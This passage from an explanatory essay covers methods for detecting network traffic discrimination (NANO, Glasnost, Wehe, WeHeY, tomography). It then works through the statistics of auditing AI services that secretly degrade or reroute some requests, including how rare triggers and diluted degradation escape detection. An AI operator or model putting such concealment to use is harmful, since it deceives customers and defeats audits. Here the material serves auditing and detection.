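NANO identified the discriminating provider each time, and it found no discrimination by D1 and D2 against the services they left alone. The sizes of the effects are less certain. If the baseline is the average of the other providers, the effects within a stratum must add up to zero, but those in the first row add up to about −508. Differences in which strata each provider's clients covered could explain part of the gap. The experiments may also have used a baseline closer to the neutral providers' speed.

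Tariq then tried to infer the provider's rule by labelling each stratum as slowed or not and training a decision tree, which finds yes-or-no questions that separate the two groups. For D1's long downloads, the tree put the start of the slowdown at 10,103 packets, and the true limit was 10,000. It correctly left out location and classified strata with 89% accuracy and a 7% false positive rate. For BitTorrent, it found most of the address blocks that D2 targeted, with 76% accuracy and a 14% false positive rate. The method can only find rules based on something NANO records.

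These conditions were favourable because Tariq had created the main confounder himself. The long-download experiment used about 100,000 measurements in some 1,900 strata, and only the server's location and the length of the download varied. Real users differ in many more ways. Five browsers, four operating systems, 24 hours of the day and 100 locations already make 48,000 strata. Tariq used only strata in which at least three providers had 20 measurements each. Meeting that standard in all 48,000 would take at least 2.88 million measurements, with 20 from each of three providers in every stratum. In 2010 NANO still had too few volunteers to support conclusions about any real provider.

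### Confounders that nobody recorded

Stratification can adjust only for what the program recorded. A computer's own traffic does not show, for instance, how heavily other people in the household are using the connection. If one provider sells mostly to large families, NANO may wrongly attribute slowdowns caused by heavy household use to discrimination by the provider.

*Pitfalls of data-driven networking* (Sruthi, Rao and Ribeiro, 2020) gives an example from video streaming. A player requests a 1-megabyte piece of video when the line carries 1 megabyte per second, and a 2-megabyte piece when it carries 2. Every download takes one second, so size appears in the logs to have no effect on download time. But the larger piece would have taken two seconds on the slower line. The bandwidth at each moment affects both the choice of size and the download time, and the logs do not contain it. Picking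 sizes at random does not fully solve the problem, because each download starts when the previous one ends, so earlier choices affect the conditions under which later downloads run.

Tariq proposed a check for missing confounders. He trained a model to predict throughput from the provider and the recorded confounders, then looked at its errors on new data. The errors centred on zero and correlated only weakly with throughput (0.01 to 0.08), so he concluded that a major confounder was unlikely to be missing.

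The first half of this check is weak. If nobody had recorded distance in the example above, the model would learn that A's customers average 5.2 megabits and the others 7. Its errors would still average zero, and it would wrongly attribute the effect of distance to A. The correlation might reveal that something was missing, but any unrecorded cause of varying speeds could produce it, even one unrelated to the provider.

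Volunteers also select themselves. Salamatian (2025), in *The Internet as Sisyphus*, points out that people may run a speed test because they have just changed provider or because their service is bad. Those who test without having changed mostly have bad service, so a collection of speed tests can make changing provider look beneficial when it makes no difference. The decision to test is what statisticians call a *collider*, a variable with two causes. NANO's program avoided this problem by running continuously, but people still chose whether to install it. Weighting the data only partly corrects for this self-selection. *Stratifying the Digital Divide* (2026), a study of speed tests in six American metropolitan areas, corrected for the number of tests from each neighbourhood but could not correct for which residents ran them.

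### The dispute over passive and active tests

Tariq and colleagues argued that probes are easy to evade, because a provider can recognise them and give them better service. To evade a test that uses passive data, the provider would have to improve the traffic it wants to slow. The tester also doesn't need to guess the mechanism, since dropped packets and slow queues both reduce throughput. Tariq acknowledged that evasion is still possible, because a provider could slow some customers and speed up others, leaving the average unchanged. He suggested comparing more of the distribution than its average, and looking at shorter periods.

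Dischinger and colleagues considered passive tools too error-prone. Two ordinary transfers can differ in operating system, network settings, packet size and the timing of bursts. A passive tool has to account for all of these, and such a complex analysis can introduce mistakes. Paired flows avoid these differences. Dischinger and colleagues also wanted to give each user an answer about their own line, which pooled results cannot reliably provide.

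NANO's inferences are correct only if its volunteers have supplied data on every important confounder and each stratum includes customers of several providers, most of which treat the service fairly. A paired test needs a probe that passes for the real application, a control that gets ordinary treatment, and a policy that is in force during the test.

The paired test has a better record than NANO as evidence against a particular provider, because Dischinger and colleagues measured its false positives on real lines whose providers they knew were not discriminating. NANO never had such a trial. Passive data are more useful for finding treatment that nobody thought to test for. Dischinger and colleagues said that passive measurements might help Glasnost detect slowdowns that depend on the time or on how much a customer has used the line. Tariq also enabled NANO's program to request web pages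 on command, to fill strata that had too few measurements. Investigators could use passive data to identify possible discrimination, then test for it with paired flows.

### When one group's treatment changes the other's

On a congested network, the treatment of one user often affects others. Comparisons between users usually assume that there is no such *interference*. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a study of a cap on video quality that Netflix introduced early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The cap reduced congestion, but in an ordinary randomised test on a congested network, capped sessions had 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones.

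To find out why, they used two similar links between Netflix and one internet provider, both congested at peak hours. For five days they capped 95% of sessions on the first link and 5% on the second, about 14 million sessions in all. Capped sessions again seemed about 5% slower than uncapped sessions on the same link. But compared with uncapped sessions on the second link, throughput on the first link was 12% higher for capped sessions and 16% higher for the few uncapped ones. The cap had delayed congestion for every session on the first link, so comparing sessions within that link could not show the benefit.

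The same thing can happen when a provider slows video for half the customers on a busy link, which frees capacity for the other half. A comparison of the two halves correctly shows that the provider treats them differently, but it overstates how much the slowed customers lose relative to having no policy. NANO's comparison between providers is less prone to this error because their customers mostly use separate lines. But if two providers share a crowded route to the service, slowing one provider's customers speeds up the other's, which raises the baseline.

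Spang and colleagues recommend *switchback* experiments, which switch nearly all of a network's traffic between the old and new treatment, for example on randomly chosen days. When they reconstructed such an experiment from their own data, its estimates were close to those from the two links. An outside tester can't switch a provider's policy on and off, so they have to find variation that already exists.

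### Measurements designed to show causes

M-Lab's speed tests spread users evenly over nearby servers without regard to network conditions. *Detecting Anomalous Topology, Routing Policies, and Congested Interconnections at Internet Scale* (Mathis, 2026) uses this variation to compare customers of the same provider who reached different servers. In São Paulo in November 2025, Telefônica's customers got matching speeds from all three servers. Claro's customers did not, and their speeds from one server clustered sharply at 100 megabits per second, which suggests a limit on each connection somewhere along the path. Spreading users evenly balances their equipment and habits across servers without researchers having to identify them. But users are not assigned to providers this way, so the comparison cannot show how a Claro customer would have fared with Telefônica.

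In a paper for the HotNets networking workshop, Salamatian wants measurement systems to produce more such comparisons. Researchers would first draw a diagram of what they think influences what, to see which measurements they need. The systems would start measuring automatically when a route changed or maintenance began, and would record why they took each measurement. They would also let researchers vary conditions themselves, for example by switching a connection between IPv4 and IPv6, the two versions of internet addressing, to change its route. Analysts would also use the timing of people's speed tests as evidence about the network, since bad service prompts many of these tests.

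For a change that has already happened, he recommends a *synthetic control*. The analyst finds a weighted mix of unaffected networks whose past performance closely tracked that of the affected one, and uses it to estimate how the affected network would have performed without the change. If a provider began slowing video in June, the analyst would use the mix's June speeds to estimate how fast the provider's video would otherwise have been. The method fails if the change also affected the comparison networks, or if something else, such as an equipment upgrade, happened at the same time.

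Salamatian used the method to test the common belief that delays fall when a network joins a local exchange point, where networks pass traffic directly to one another. He studied eight combinations of network and city in South Africa whose traffic had begun to cross an exchange in Johannesburg. The estimated changes ranged from a drop of 7.3 milliseconds to a rise of 3.4 milliseconds, and none had a p-value below 0.05. The largest drop, in Polokwane, had a p-value of 0.33, so ordinary variation could easily account for it.

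## Pooled tests and locating the responsible network

A weak signal can mislead one Wehe user by slowing the YouTube replay but not the control. This is unlikely to happen to hundreds of the same provider's customers, so Li and colleagues pooled the results of 1,045,413 tests, which 126,249 people ran on the networks of 2,735 providers between January 2018 and January 2019. Pooling can show that a provider's customers get slower video, and often the exact speed limit, but not who imposes the limit, because a replay may cross several companies' networks between the server and the phone.

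### From many tests to one speed limit

Li and colleagues grouped the tests by provider and app, so all YouTube tests on Sprint formed one group. They included tests in which Wehe had found no difference. They analyzed only providers with at least 100 tests, or at least 10 in which Wehe had found a difference. They chose these minimums because the minimums avoided false positives, and 144 providers met them.

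For each group, Li and colleagues pooled the speed measurements from the original replays and, separately, those from the inverted replays. They then compared the two sets with the same resampled Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Wehe uses for a single user. With enough tests, busy cells and weak signals should affect both sets about equally. But large sets also make the test sensitive to very small differences. Each replay yields at least 100 measurements, so 1,000 tests put at least 100,000 in each set, and a gap D of only 0.01 then gives a p-value far below 0.05. Li and colleagues mention no minimum speed difference for this step, so a low p-value is weak evidence by itself.

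Li and colleagues then looked for a speed limit. If a provider limits video to 2 megabits per second, many customers' replays will average about 2, however fast their connections are. Without a limit, the averages should spread over a wide range. To find shared speeds, they used *kernel density estimation*, which draws a narrow bell curve around each replay's average speed and adds the curves together, so that a speed shared by many replays appears as a peak.

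The researchers also had to set a minimum height for a peak to count. For each group, they generated artificial data in which 98% of the averages were spread evenly over the observed range and 2% had the same value. They used the height of the curve at that value as the threshold, so the method can detect a limit that affects only about 2% of tests. Real speeds are not spread evenly, as the researchers acknowledged, so some peaks above the threshold have nothing to do with the app.

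On Sprint, the original YouTube replays had peaks near 2 and 10 megabits per second. The inverted replays also had a peak near 10, so Li and colleagues discarded that speed, which may have reflected a limit on all of a customer's traffic or the capability of the radio technology. They concluded that 2 megabits was the limit because that peak appeared only in the original replays, and was still there when they looked only at tests in which the app had reported a difference. In January 2018 the limit affected only 4.8% of the YouTube replays on Sprint. Li and colleagues suspect that it applied only to uncommon plans, such as the prepaid one on which they found the same limit in their own tests. Because this method discards shared peaks, it would have missed a 10 megabit limit on YouTube if Sprint had also applied one on some plans.

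Testing T-Mobile required an extra step because it let the first part of a video through at full speed. One Netflix replay ran at up to 20 megabits per second for a few seconds, then dropped to 1.5. If a 30-second replay receives 7 megabytes at 20 megabits per second and the rest at 1.5, it averages about 3.2 megabits per second, more than twice the actual limit.

To find such delays, Li and colleagues used *change-point detection*, which finds when the level of a series of measurements shifts. They kept only replays with exactly one shift and checked that the speeds before and after it differed. A fading signal would cause drops at random points, but the drops in Netflix replays on T-Mobile clustered at 7 megabytes, much more clearly than at any particular time. The carrier apparently started limiting speed after a set amount of data rather than a set time. The researchers then removed the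 fast part of each replay and estimated the speed limit from the rest. They had tuned the method on their own Netflix replays over T-Mobile, so this example is not an independent test of it.

T-Mobile gave NBC Sports the same 7 megabytes at full speed and Amazon Prime Video 6, but it slowed YouTube from the start.

### What the pooled tests found

The original and inverted replays differed for 39 of the 144 providers. Li and colleagues also found a fixed speed limit for 30 of them, in seven countries, counting Etisalat in the United Arab Emirates twice, once for its mobile network and once for Wi-Fi. The most common limit was 1.5 megabits per second, a speed that providers usually sell as low-resolution video. Limits ranged from 0.5 megabits per second at Boost Mobile to 6 at a regional provider in Ontario, and two Emirati operators blocked Skype completely. YouTube was the most frequent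 target. Of the 30 entries, 24 were mobile networks, and at least three of the six Wi-Fi entries were satellite providers.

Li and colleagues do not know why the other nine providers' replays differed. The pooled test's sensitivity could explain some cases, and a limit that varies from moment to moment or affects fewer than 2% of tests could explain others.

Carriers had argued that they needed to slow video to protect their networks at busy times. If that was the reason for the limits, they should appear more often during the day than at night. Li and colleagues could check this for 71 combinations of provider and app, and found no effect of the time of day in 60. Another four had fewer than 30 tests. In the remaining seven, the limit appeared less often at busy times, probably because the network was already slower than the limit. So the limits seem to have applied around the clock, as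 Comcast's resets had.

In tests from January 2018, Skype video calls over Sprint ran at no more than about 1.5 megabits per second, but the difference in treatment disappeared after September. When Li and colleagues asked about Skype and other apps that October, a Sprint spokesperson said that the company did "not single out Skype or any individual content provider in this way". That may have been true of Skype by then, but in January 2019 the researchers still found limits on particular video services in their own replays over Sprint, and they describe the denial as false.

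The researchers checked the pooled method against their own replays on the four big American carriers. They ran these replays in January 2018, May 2018 and January 2019 (only in January 2019 for Sprint), and analysed volunteers' tests from the same months. In every case they could compare, the two sources agreed on which apps a carrier slowed and which it left alone. This is good evidence for the pooled method on the four carriers, each with more than 35,000 volunteer tests, but weaker evidence for it on a provider like Israel's HOTmobile, which had 23.

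The volunteers were not typical customers. More than 60% of the tests came from the United States, and 77,000 of them took place on a single day, when a news article drew attention to the app. Volunteers tended to have newer phones, and few used low-cost carriers. The recordings came from apps popular in the United States, so Wehe could miss throttling of apps that people prefer elsewhere. Wehe also has no data on users' plans, so the 4.8% on Sprint is not the share of Sprint's customers with a limit. We also can't infer how common throttling is worldwide from the 30 out of 144. Ten positive tests were enough to qualify, so the 144 probably include too many providers that throttle.

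### Contradictions between paths

In *Network Neutrality Inference*, Zhang, Mara and Argyraki (2014) asked when measurements from the edge of a network can reveal that a link inside it treats traffic unequally. They adapted *network tomography*, which estimates the condition of hidden links from the performance of the paths that cross them. Tomography normally assumes that each link treats all paths alike. If a link does not, the equations relating links to paths may have no solution, and this contradiction is evidence of differential treatment.

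Suppose that link A leads from a server towards three customers, whose own lines are B, C and D. Path 1 runs over A and B to customer 1, path 2 over A and C to customer 2, and path 3 over A and D to customer 3. The customers' own lines work perfectly. Link A never drops packets for customer 1, but in half of all short intervals it drops packets for customers 2 and 3. Testers can only record how often each path is clear, meaning free of noticeable packet loss.

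Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities that each link is clear in a given interval. If every link treated all paths alike, and links lost packets independently of one another, these equations would hold:

| Paths measured | Share of intervals in which they are clear | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 100% | ab = 1 |
| Path 2 | 50% | ac = 0.5 |
| Path 3 | 50% | ad = 0.5 |
| Paths 2 and 3 together | 50% | acd = 0.5 |

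No probability can exceed 1, so the first equation requires a = 1. Dividing the fourth equation by the third gives c = 1, and the second then gives a = 0.5. Link A cannot be clear both all the time and half the time, so it must treat path 1 differently from the others. The measurement of paths 2 and 3 together is essential because if lines C and D were simply faulty, both paths would be clear together in only 25% of intervals.

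Without customer 3, the contradiction disappears. Path 1 is always clear and path 2 is clear half the time, which is what a faulty line C would produce. More measurements of the same two paths will not help, however precise they are.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general rule that treats the discriminating link as two imaginary links in a row. All of the link's traffic crosses the first, and only the disfavoured traffic crosses the second. The discrimination is observable if and only if at least one of these imaginary links carries a set of paths that no real link carries. With three customers, the second link carries paths 2 and 3, and no real link carries exactly those two. With two customers, it carries only path 2, and so does line C. The method also cannot detect an operator that degrades all of one customer's traffic, because that customer's own line carries exactly the same paths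 as the second link.

The proof assumes that testers know the routes and that links lose packets independently. If lines C and D ran through the same faulty street cabinet and the testers' map did not show it, customers 2 and 3 would lose packets together, and link A would wrongly appear to discriminate. The proof also assumes that whenever a discriminating link drops favoured traffic, it drops disfavoured traffic too.

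Real measurements never fit the equations perfectly, even on a neutral network. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how inconsistent each set of equations was and sorted the results into two clusters, one more inconsistent than the other. On an emulated network with a single shared link, this method gave the right answer in every experiment, even when some paths carried 1-megabit transfers and others 10-gigabit ones. On a network of 24 links, three of which throttled long transfers, it found all three and flagged no neutral links, but it could only narrow the location to a stretch of 2.7 links on average.

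Mara, one of the three researchers, continued the work in a doctoral thesis at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, titled *Network Neutrality Inference using Network Tomography* (2018). Mara showed that imperfect measurements can badly distort the results of such methods, and developed one that accounts for the errors. Mara then used it to investigate providers suspected of slowing BitTorrent and of giving priority to speed tests, which would make their connections look faster than they were. Mara found reliable evidence against both practices, despite circumstantial evidence for them.

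This is stronger than a test that merely fails to find anything. It applies to the providers Mara studied at that time, so it does not contradict Glasnost's 2008 and 2009 findings about BitTorrent.

### Two servers and one limiter

Shmeis and colleagues built WeHeY to find out whether a slowdown detected by Wehe happens inside the user's provider. It uses two servers whose routes to the phone meet only inside that provider's network, so the routes form a Y. Both servers send the app's replay at the same time, and then both send the inverted version as a control. If the app's replay runs slower than the control on both routes, WeHeY checks for signs that the two replays passed through the same limiter. A shared limiter must be on the stem of the Y, inside the provider's network.

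WeHeY has two ways to recognise a shared limiter. The first works when the provider limits each customer separately. Suppose one server alone can send video at 2 megabits per second. If two servers together also send only 2, they are sharing one limit, but if they send 4, each route probably has its own. To judge whether the totals match, WeHeY compares the difference between them with the usual variation between Wehe tests that the same customer ran less than ten minutes apart.

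Some limiters could instead throttle many customers' video traffic together, so the totals need not match. For these, WeHeY checks whether packet losses on the two routes rise and fall together. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the measurements rather than their size.

The team had first tried the kind of tomography that Zhang and colleagues used, which classifies each interval as clear or lossy. This failed even when both routes went through the same limiter. If the limiter drops 4% of packets on average, one route may lose 3.9% and the other 4.1% in the same interval, so a 4% threshold classifies the first as clear and the second as lossy. In emulated tests with TCP traffic, the best version of this approach missed at least 66% of shared limiters.

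Shmeis and colleagues tried the first method on five American mobile carriers that disclose limits on video, running about 50 tests on each. It located the limit in 90%, 90%, 94% and 98% of the tests on four carriers, but in only 16% on the fifth. That carrier seems to start limiting only after some condition is met, which happens sooner with two servers than with one. In one test the limit began after 22 seconds with one server and after 5 seconds with two, so the totals did not match. Comparing only the speeds after the limit begins should solve this, but the team had not yet implemented it.

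They also tested for false positives by having a third server send video to the same phone. The first two servers then shared the limit with it, so their total should have fallen short. WeHeY wrongly reported a match only once.

Shmeis and colleagues could not test the second method on a real provider, because they knew of none that disclosed a limit shared by many customers. In 319 emulated tests, it missed no shared limiters. In simulations with two separate but identical limiters, which should be especially easy to mistake for one, it wrongly reported a shared limiter in 1.1% to 3.8% of cases. Under severe throttling, it missed 19.2% of shared limiters, mostly when the servers had to resend more than 20% of their packets. Shmeis and colleagues consider such high rates uncommon, although Li and colleagues had measured 23% on Verizon and up to 26% on T-Mobile while streaming Netflix.

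WeHeY works only when there is a record of the routes to the user's network and two servers whose routes meet in the right place. In April 2023, there was a complete record for 52% of Wehe's users and a suitable pair of servers for 74% of those, or about 38% of all users. This is a rough lower bound, because M-Lab normally directs users to nearby servers, whose routes are less likely to meet in the right place.

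WeHeY also cannot locate a limit that applies to each connection separately, as AT&T's did in 2019, or one that delays packets without dropping any. In these cases it finds no evidence, but the provider may still be responsible.

In a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Localizing Traffic Differentiation Practices on the Internet*, Shmeis describes WeHeY as a prototype that the team had not yet released to users. In a blog post from the same year, *Measuring How Networks Manage Internet Traffic Helps Uphold Net Neutrality*, Shmeis says that the team was working on adding WeHeY to Wehe.

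### How regulators use Wehe

By 2019 a European telecommunications regulator, the FCC, the US Federal Trade Commission and several American legislators had used Li and colleagues' findings. The French regulator, Arcep, has offered Wehe to the public since 2018. Arcep's *L’état de l’internet en France* (2026) reports more than 696,000 tests in France since then, including about 8,000 in 2025. Wehe can also test whether a provider treats some ports differently, by comparing encrypted web traffic on a chosen port with the same traffic on port 443.

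When Wehe finds a significant difference, it prompts French users to report it on Arcep's complaints website, and the regulator examines each case individually. Arcep can also require providers to supply information about how they manage traffic. It therefore treats a positive test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

The website received 97 complaints about net neutrality in 2025, down from 618 in 2018, but this drop does not show that French providers have improved. Li and colleagues found no throttling by French mobile providers in 2018, when it was already illegal, even though they had many tests from France. People may have lost interest in the subject.

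Wehe is still available for phones, and volunteers had run more than 2 million tests by early 2024, according to Shmeis. Newer versions include recordings of TikTok, Instagram and Discord, and a button for sending a complaint to the FCC.

The app's description in Apple's App Store warns that a single "Differentiation detected" result does not establish a breach of the European Union's open internet regulation. The result may be a false positive, or another company's network may be responsible. Even if the provider did slow the tested app, the regulation permits some kinds of traffic management, and a phone test cannot determine whether the slowing was one of them.

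M-Lab is less cautious in its guide to the data, where it says that a positive result indicates deliberate policy, not random congestion. The app's warning fits the evidence better, since congestion can last through both pairs of replays. The guide also includes a database query that counts each carrier's positive tests over the past week. These counts include false positives and depend on who ran the app and which plans they had. Ranking carriers by these counts risks repeating Vuze's mistake of ranking providers by resets.

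## How many queries a test needs

Ten uploads of each kind were often enough to expose interference as severe as Comcast's. AI services are harder to test because a model gets some questions wrong no matter who asks, an operator may degrade only a few requests, and the auditor usually pays for every query. Before starting, the auditor needs to work out how many queries are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

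### Comparing two success rates

Suppose an auditor suspects that a service gives worse answers to one type of account. They send it questions with known answers, some from accounts of that type and some from control accounts, and count the correct replies. If p₁ is the control accounts' success rate and p₂ the suspected accounts', each group needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

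queries. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. For a 5% false positive rate z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. If the success rate falls from 80% to 70%, then

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference, is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. With 290 queries per group, it is about 3.6 percentage points. The auditor reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 7 points. A true difference of 10 points is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so the measured difference falls below the threshold by chance in 20% of tests.

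Sending the same questions from both types of account reduces the number of queries the test needs, because a hard question lowers both success rates and so affects the difference between them less. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the reduction in variance as twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs about 147 questions, each sent once from each type of account, instead of 290 per group. Miller's example with the same correlation states that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.

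### Dilution

Now suppose the operator degrades only one in ten of the suspected accounts' requests. The degraded requests still succeed 70% of the time and the rest 80%, so the group's overall rate is 79%. The auditor has to detect a difference of 1 percentage point, which takes about 25,600 queries per group.

Detecting a difference ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many queries, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The exact factor here is 88, because the variance also falls a little.

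| Share of probes that the operator degrades | Success rate of the suspected group | Queries per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 290 |
| 50% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 10% | 79% | 25,600 |
| 1% | 79.9% | 2.5 million |
| 0.03% | 79.997% | 2.8 billion |

The number of queries needed rises this fast when the auditor compares averages, because the extra wrong answers are hard to distinguish from the ordinary ones. It rises more slowly if a single reply can reveal the differential treatment. Suppose an operator secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model, and every reply from that model contains a phrase the advertised one never uses. To have an 80% chance of seeing the phrase, an auditor needs 16 queries if the operator diverts 10% of requests and 161 if it diverts 1%. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) also found, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, that the number of queries grows roughly in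 inverse proportion to the diverted share when enough replies are distinctive. If the advertised model sometimes uses the phrase too, the number again grows with the inverse square of the diverted share once that share is small enough.

### Rare triggers

If an operator degrades 0.03% of requests, the chance that n random requests include at least one of them is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ. This chance reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. The 0.03% is Anthropic's estimate of the share of traffic that its original hidden limits on Fable 5 would affect, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

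A test can include degraded requests and still fail to detect them. A sample of 10,000 queries contains three degraded requests on average, but if the usual success rate is 80%, it also contains about 2,000 ordinary failures. Even if every degraded request failed outright, detecting the difference by comparing average success rates would take about 44 million queries per group.

An outside auditor cannot draw a random sample of real traffic, because only the operator has all of it and much of it consists of customers' private work. Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that random sampling is difficult when the population is hard to define. Auditors can write their own prompts or use a public collection, but the share of those prompts that triggers the treatment may be zero, or far more than 0.03%. Sampling customers instead of requests would not solve the problem.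 Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so an auditor would need about 3,000 randomly chosen organisations to cooperate for a 95% chance of including even one affected organisation.

Probing the suspected trigger directly takes far fewer queries. If an auditor sends only requests about building frontier models and the operator degrades all of them, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% again takes about 290 queries per group. If the operator's filter recognises only half the probes, it takes about 1,090. But the auditor has to guess the trigger and find control questions that are equally hard but do not set it off. The auditor also cannot tell from the result how many customers the treatment affects.

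### How often a positive result is right

A test with few errors can still produce mostly false accusations if the treatment is rare. Suppose 100,000 customers run a test with a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 1.7%. These rates come from the short Glasnost test by Dischinger and colleagues and are only an illustration, not evidence about the accuracy of any AI test.

| | Operator degrades service for 10% of customers | Operator degrades service for 0.03% of customers |
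|---|---|---|
| Affected customers | 10,000 | 30 |
| Correct positive results | 9,830 | 29 |
| False positive results | 630 | 700 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 94% | 4% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, nearly everyone who runs it is unaffected, and 0.7% of so many people is far more than the 30 who could give a correct positive. If π is the share of customers affected, a positive result is right with probability

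0.983π / [0.983π + 0.007(1 − π)].

A second positive result raises the probability from 4% to about 86% if the errors of the two tests are independent. But whatever caused a false positive in the first test may still be present in the second, as the faulty address translator was throughout the University of Colorado's tests. Someone whose answers became worse on the day they changed account type also has better reason to believe a positive result than someone who ran the test out of curiosity.

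### Searching among many triggers

An auditor who doesn't know what triggers the differential treatment may test many candidate triggers. If there is no differential treatment and the auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 p-values must then be below 0.0025. To keep 80% power to detect a fall from 80% to 70%, the auditor needs about 550 queries per group instead of 290. With 1,000 candidates, the number rises only to about 890. The number of candidates therefore increases the total far more than the correction does, and testing all 1,000 takes nearly 1.8 million queries.

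Searching in two stages takes fewer queries. The auditor first tests all 1,000 candidates at the ordinary 5% threshold with 290 queries per group, or 580,000 queries. This stage produces about 50 false positives and detects a real trigger 80% of the time. The auditor then retests the 50 or so candidates that passed, using new queries and a threshold of 0.001, which takes about 630 queries per group, or some 65,000 in all. The two stages together use little more than a third as many queries as the single-stage search, but a real trigger has to pass both, so the chance of finding it falls to 64%.

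The second stage needs fresh data because chance can help a trigger pass the first. A harmless trigger passes only if its answers happened to look bad, and those same answers will look just as bad when the auditor analyses them again. Even for a real trigger, the first stage tends to exaggerate the effect, since a trigger is more likely to pass when chance has enlarged the difference. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data from one audit in another invalidates the usual statistical guarantees. They add that fresh data alone does not solve the problem of multiple tests, so the second stage also needs a stricter threshold.

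Auditors who only want a list of leads can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the triggers they report, instead of the chance of any error. With a rate of 10%, about one lead in ten may be false, which is acceptable if someone will investigate each lead before accusing the operator.

### Queries that are not independent

The sample sizes above assume that each query adds independent evidence. Ten answers to one question add less evidence than single answers to ten different questions, because they share that question's difficulty. Suppose an auditor asks 30 questions ten times each, and the success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. By Miller's formulas, the 300 answers estimate the model's overall success rate only as precisely as single answers to 75 different questions would.

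Ignoring this makes the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. An auditor who gave the two groups different passages and used the naive figure would get a false positive in about half of tests instead of 5%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, attributes the factor of three to repeated sampling of the same item, but in Miller's data it came from different questions about the same passage.

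The solution is to treat each question, with all its repetitions and rewordings, as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for finding changes in a model's behaviour, does this by resampling whole questions instead of individual rewordings.

Pairing also helps here, because giving both types of account the same questions cancels out differences in difficulty. Repeated answers are then good evidence about whether the service treats the accounts alike on those questions, but weaker evidence about questions the auditor didn't ask.

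The operator can also make queries dependent. If it assigns each account to one of two models every morning, an auditor who sends 300 queries from one account that day observes only one assignment. To observe more assignments, they would need to spread the queries over many accounts or many days.

### Checking the results as they arrive

An auditor who pays for each query will want to stop once the evidence is clear. Ordinary tests do not allow this, because their error rates hold only when the number of queries is fixed in advance. If the auditor recalculates the p-value after every reply and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false positive. With no limit on the number of queries, the auditor would eventually accuse even an honest operator.

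One solution is to fix the number of queries beforehand, as Zhang, Zhang and Qin do. Another is to use *e-values*, which remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the operator's honesty, which makes no profit on average if the operator is honest.

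Suppose the advertised model gives an unusual reply 5% of the time and a cheaper substitute gives one every time. If the operator sends 10% of requests to the substitute, 14.5% of all replies are unusual. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets the full amount on each reply. An unusual reply multiplies the money by 0.145/0.05 = 2.9, and any other reply multiplies it by 0.855/0.95 = 0.9. If the operator is honest, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1. Four unusual replies out of 20 turn the dollar into about $13, while two turn it into about $1.26.

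Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits how often such bets succeed by luck. If the operator is honest, the chance that the dollar ever grows to 1/α dollars is at most α. An auditor who accepts a 10% risk of a false accusation can therefore stop as soon as they have $10.

This calculation requires the probability of each reply, which the auditor usually doesn't know. Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, get around this by comparing the real reply with simulated ones. For each possible routing fraction, the share of requests that goes to the substitute, the auditor draws K new replies from their own copies of the two models, mixed in that proportion. A scoring function T then rates how strongly each reply counts against that fraction. If y₀ is the real reply and y₁ to y_K are the simulated ones, the e-value is

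E = (K + 1) T(y₀) / [T(y₀) + T(y₁) + … + T(y_K)].

If the fraction is correct, the real reply is another draw from the same mixture, so E averages exactly 1. The auditor multiplies the e-values from successive replies and rules out a fraction when its product reaches 10. If the auditor rules out zero, it concludes that the service is not honest. A poor scoring function means the test needs more queries, but it does not increase false accusations as long as the auditor chooses it before seeing the reply.

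Cortinovis and colleagues tried this with two versions of the language model Qwen3, a larger one as the advertised model and a smaller one as the substitute. They asked for either eight random digits or a random number from 1 to 100. The replies were real, but the researchers simulated the routing, so they knew the true fraction. They ran 200 audits of 300 queries for each prompt and routing fraction. For comparison, they included a betting test that records only whether each reply is unusual, and an ordinary 90% confidence interval that they recalculated after every reply.

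| Method | Median queries to rule out honest service, 10% routed | Median queries to rule out honest service, 30% routed | Audits that ever ruled out the true fraction, worst case for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLICE | 16–17 | 5 | 8–9% |
| Betting test | 73–81 | 21–23 | 6–7% |
| Ordinary interval, checked continuously | 21–24 | 4 | 66–70% |

The ordinary interval's errors come from using it in a way it was not designed for. SLICE's guarantee requires a wider range of possible fractions. With 10% of requests routed to the substitute, its final range was about 9 percentage points wide, compared with 6 for the ordinary interval.

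Sixteen queries is also a favourable figure, because the smaller model answered the digit prompt with "0123456789" in 95% of replies and the larger model never did. Preparation took many more replies than the audit, with 10,000 from each model to build the scores for each prompt and another 20 simulated replies for every audited query. The method assumes that all replies come from the two known models, at known settings, and that the operator routes each query independently. It has little power to detect a third model.

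### What a null result permits

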